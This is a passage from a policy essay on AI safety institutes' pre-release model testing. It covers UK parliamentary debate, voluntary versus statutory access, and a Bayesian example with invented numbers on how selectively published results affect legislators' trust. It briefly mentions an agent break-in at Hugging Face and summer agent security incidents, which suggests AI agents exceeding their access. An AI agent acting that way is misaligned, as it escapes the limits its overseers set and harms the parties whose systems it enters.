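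Companies have reason to prefer this arrangement. OpenAI endorsed the audits in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). At the end of that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House on a voluntary plan that also includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Under a voluntary plan, a company can choose a lenient auditor or stop hiring one, whereas the FRONTIER Act would fine a developer up to $1 million per violation per day.

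By September the House had only referred the bill to committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed principles that give federal testing a role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Bills that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in early January 2027.

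### The argument in Westminster

British legislators have worried about the institute's access and independence almost since it opened. In 2024 the Commons science committee was concerned by suggestions that the institute could not get access to unreleased models, according to Computer Weekly. That year a Lords committee warned about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials who oversee it. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (House of Lords, 2024), called for stronger governance and transparency measures at the institute.

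The fullest recent argument took place on 8 July 2026, and the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) has the transcript. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether it was satisfactory that the institute could not compel companies to hand over models. Narayan's defence of the voluntary system went roughly as follows:

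1. What matters is the outcome, which is that Britain can examine models and reduce their risks before release.
2. To his knowledge, no country, certainly none outside the United States, was getting early access because a law required it.
3. Britain was the only country outside the United States with early access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.
4. The companies cooperated because the institute was good at its job, so a change to the system had to be judged by whether it would keep that access.

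He did not rule out a law. He also argued that a law could not reach open models from China, so the country had to strengthen its defences whatever it did about American companies.

Maynard replied that, by the institute's own account, it had been unable to verify that the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, and its results on Fable 5 were interim because it had so little time. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and pointed to the results in the companies' system cards. The two men were partly talking about different tests, because the institute had measured both models' hacking abilities at length, but Maynard's examples concerned safeguards.

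Narayan's third point was strong in July, but events soon weakened it. In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, after the White House had asked companies to put American testers ahead of British ones. The institute was no less competent than before, so competence was evidently not enough to secure access. His second point was out of date within a month, when the EU AI Office gained its legal powers, though by December it had not publicly used them to evaluate a model. None of this proves that a British statute would work better, because both the companies and the government that restrained them are American.

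According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), lawmakers drafting a statute would also have to choose between testing the model alone and testing an agent with tools, passwords and network access. The summer's incidents involved agents, so a law that covered only models might miss the dangers that prompted calls for it.

Those incidents also changed the questions MPs asked. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what confidence the government had in developers' own testing before release. After three years of work by the institute, she evidently still needed to ask about developers' testing. An institute can test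 a finished model well and still know little about how carefully the company tested it.

### Two committees and a prime minister

A committee of MPs and peers did call for an AI bill that month, but its reasons had little to do with the institute. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls for a bill and a new regulator because AI can discriminate, invade privacy and leave people without redress. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline. It credits the government with important steps on national security risks. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country yet had an approach to regulating AI that was fit for purpose. The report is not a verdict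 on the testing of frontier models, since the institute no longer studies bias and most of the harms in the report come from how organisations use AI.

In a session on frontier models on 13 October, the Commons business committee heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked them how they worked with the institute. The institute and senior officials came last. The committee's first check on the companies was therefore testimony from former employees, who can describe company habits that a model test can't reveal.

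Five weeks later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report. It called the institute's work "invaluable" and said its access to talent needed protecting. In the same summary it listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The committee evidently did not think the institute's voluntary tests filled that gap. It wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". It also wanted safety evidence before release and a power to halt deployment.

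This is the most informative British case because it distinguishes trust in the institute from trust in the companies it tests. The committee plainly respected the institute but still wanted the law to bind the companies.

The government has not accepted that conclusion. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill. That order has some merit, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and a British law alone could not stop them from building a model. But agreement among many governments could take years, and the institute would depend on companies' goodwill in the meantime. The business committee also wants a global convention in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency, but it does not propose waiting for one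 before acting at home.

### Evidence about trust itself

The letters and reports are indirect evidence of what legislators believe, because politicians write for an audience and cite the findings that help their case. The letters also over-represent worried legislators, since a legislator reassured by a test would have little reason to write a letter about it.

Ministers came closest to openly declaring trust in a developer. In April Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said that the institute had verified Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview. The institute had not tested the claim about unknown flaws, so its testing increased her public confidence in Anthropic more than the results justified.

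Budd, Khanna, Banks and Gillibrand's group cited no survey or experiment on whether officials believe developers more after a government test, and Narayan and Maynard argued without one. An experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give legislators and their staff the same paragraph from a system card and randomly vary what accompanies it:

- nothing
- a sentence in which the developer reports that an institute tested the model
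- the institute's own result
- the institute's own result, with its limits in the first paragraph.

Each person would then estimate how likely the developer's claim is to be true. The researchers should also ask about a claim that the institute had not tested. If confidence in that claim rose too, the test would be increasing trust in the company beyond what the institute had checked. They could also ask whether each person would vote for binding rules, because someone might believe the company and still want the rules.

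### A worked example

Even without such an experiment, it is possible to calculate how much a careful legislator ought to be reassured. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that 10% of new models have a serious hidden danger. An institute tests every model. Its test catches 60% of the dangerous ones and wrongly raises the alarm about 5% of the harmless ones. It publishes a bad result with probability r, and otherwise the result stays private. With p for the share of dangerous models, d for detection and f for false alarms, Bayes' rule gives:

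chance of danger after no bad report = p(1 − dr) / [p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)(1 − fr)]

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 models are dangerous, and the test flags 600 of the dangerous ones and 450 of the harmless ones. If the institute publishes half of its bad results, it reports 300 dangerous models and 225 harmless ones. That leaves 700 dangerous and 8,775 harmless models with no bad report, so the chance that such a model is dangerous is 700 / 9,475, or 7.4%.

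| Detection (d) | Share of bad results published (r) | Dangerous models with no bad report | Harmless models with no bad report | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | All | 400 | 8,550 | 4.5% |
| 60% | Half | 700 | 8,775 | 7.4% |
| 60% | None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| 30% | All | 700 | 8,550 | 7.6% |

If the institute never publishes bad results, a legislator learns nothing from the absence of one, however good the test was. The estimated chance of danger stays at its initial 10%. A weak test whose results are all published reassures a legislator about as much as a test twice as good with half its bad results withheld.

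Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) defines audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a problem in a client's accounts and report it. This is the product dr, where d is the chance of discovering a problem and r is the chance of reporting it once discovered. Discovery depends on skill and effort, and reporting depends on the auditor's independence from the client. DeAngelo argued that a large auditor with many clients has more to lose from a damaged reputation than it could gain by pleasing any one of them. Government institutes don't depend on fees, but they do need access to the best closed models, which only a handful of companies can give them. Losing access to one company's models would be a serious loss, so on DeAngelo's reasoning the institutes are in a weaker position than a large accounting firm.

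A published bad result changes a legislator's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous much more than a clean record does. Of the 1,050 models that the test flags, 600 are dangerous, so a bad report should raise the estimate from 10% to 57%. The best clean record lowers it only to 4.5%. This may help explain why legislators are quick to cite alarming results, such as the one on Kimi K3, and rarely mention reassuring ones.

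The formula assumes that a bad result has an effect only if it is published. But in 2025 OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a business day of the US centre's private report. If developers repaired every danger that a test found, only 400 of the 10,000 models (4%) would still be dangerous, even if the institute published nothing. That is slightly better than the best row of the table. However, legislators would have to trust the companies' own reports that the repairs had been made and had worked.

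Legislators can also learn something from a missing announcement when companies announce only good results. Suppose the institute tests half of the models, companies announce every good result and nobody publishes a bad one. The models with no announcement are then the 5,000 untested ones, of which 500 are dangerous, and the 525 that failed, of which 300 are dangerous. That makes 800 dangerous models out of 5,525, or 14.5%, so a missing announcement should now worry a legislator a little. If the government also published a list of the tested models, without results, legislators could separate the two groups. An untested model would be dangerous 10% of the time and a tested one with no announcement 57% of the time. Companies therefore have a reason to resist such a list, and legislators have a reason to ask for it.

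### Whether testing gives companies undeserved approval

Some critics would say that the institutes do harm by testing at all. An institute tests a few abilities for a few days, the developer mentions this at launch, and readers conclude that the government has approved the product. Under the formula, if a model's danger lies in an area that nobody tested, the test cannot detect it and the chance of danger remains 10%. A legislator who assumes that the test covered that area will think the chance is 4.5%.

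A trade publication wrote in 2024 that Anthropic had worked with the institutes "to ensure" that a model met the company's own safety level. In 2025 Google told TIME that the UK institute and others check its models and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception", but did not say in that sentence that the institute had received the model after release. Kendall's April speech is another example.

The institute's tests may also make it easier for ministers to refuse legislation. Ministers have repeatedly pointed to the tests when MPs and peers asked for binding rules. In July Narayan offered the institute's understanding of the models as a source of comfort, and he agreed with Maynard that the government could not stop a release. If the tests do have this effect, companies benefit from them even when the results are unflattering.

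Defenders of testing can answer that developers would make their claims anyway, and that without the institutes legislators would have nothing to compare them with. The institutes also state the limits of their work, and sceptics cite those statements. Maynard's best evidence in July came from the UK institute's admissions about GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The committee that called the institute invaluable went on to demand powers over the companies, so its respect for the institute had not made it complacent.

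The reply is convincing for people who read the caveats, as Maynard and the committee's staff did, but less so for those who hear about a test from a minister's speech or a launch post, as most legislators probably do. The amount of undeserved approval therefore depends on who describes the test and how prominently they state its limits. An institute could reduce it by opening every report with a sentence on what it did not examine, and by publicly correcting companies and ministers who overstate a result, though corrections would be awkward because the institute needs the goodwill of both.

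Private auditors might have a worse version of the same problem, since under the FRONTIER Act a developer would choose and hire its own verifier. Government can have conflicts of interest too. In the September letter, Onwurah also asked how Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, could remain chair of a public research funding agency while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. The agency is separate from the UK institute, but a legislator who sees people move between government and the companies may trust official praise of either a little less.

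Of the proposals before legislators, the confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363 might do the most to increase undeserved approval. If the clause covered test results, a company would have reason to consent to disclosure when a result was flattering and refuse when it was not, so the public would hear mostly about favourable results, with a government centre's name on them.
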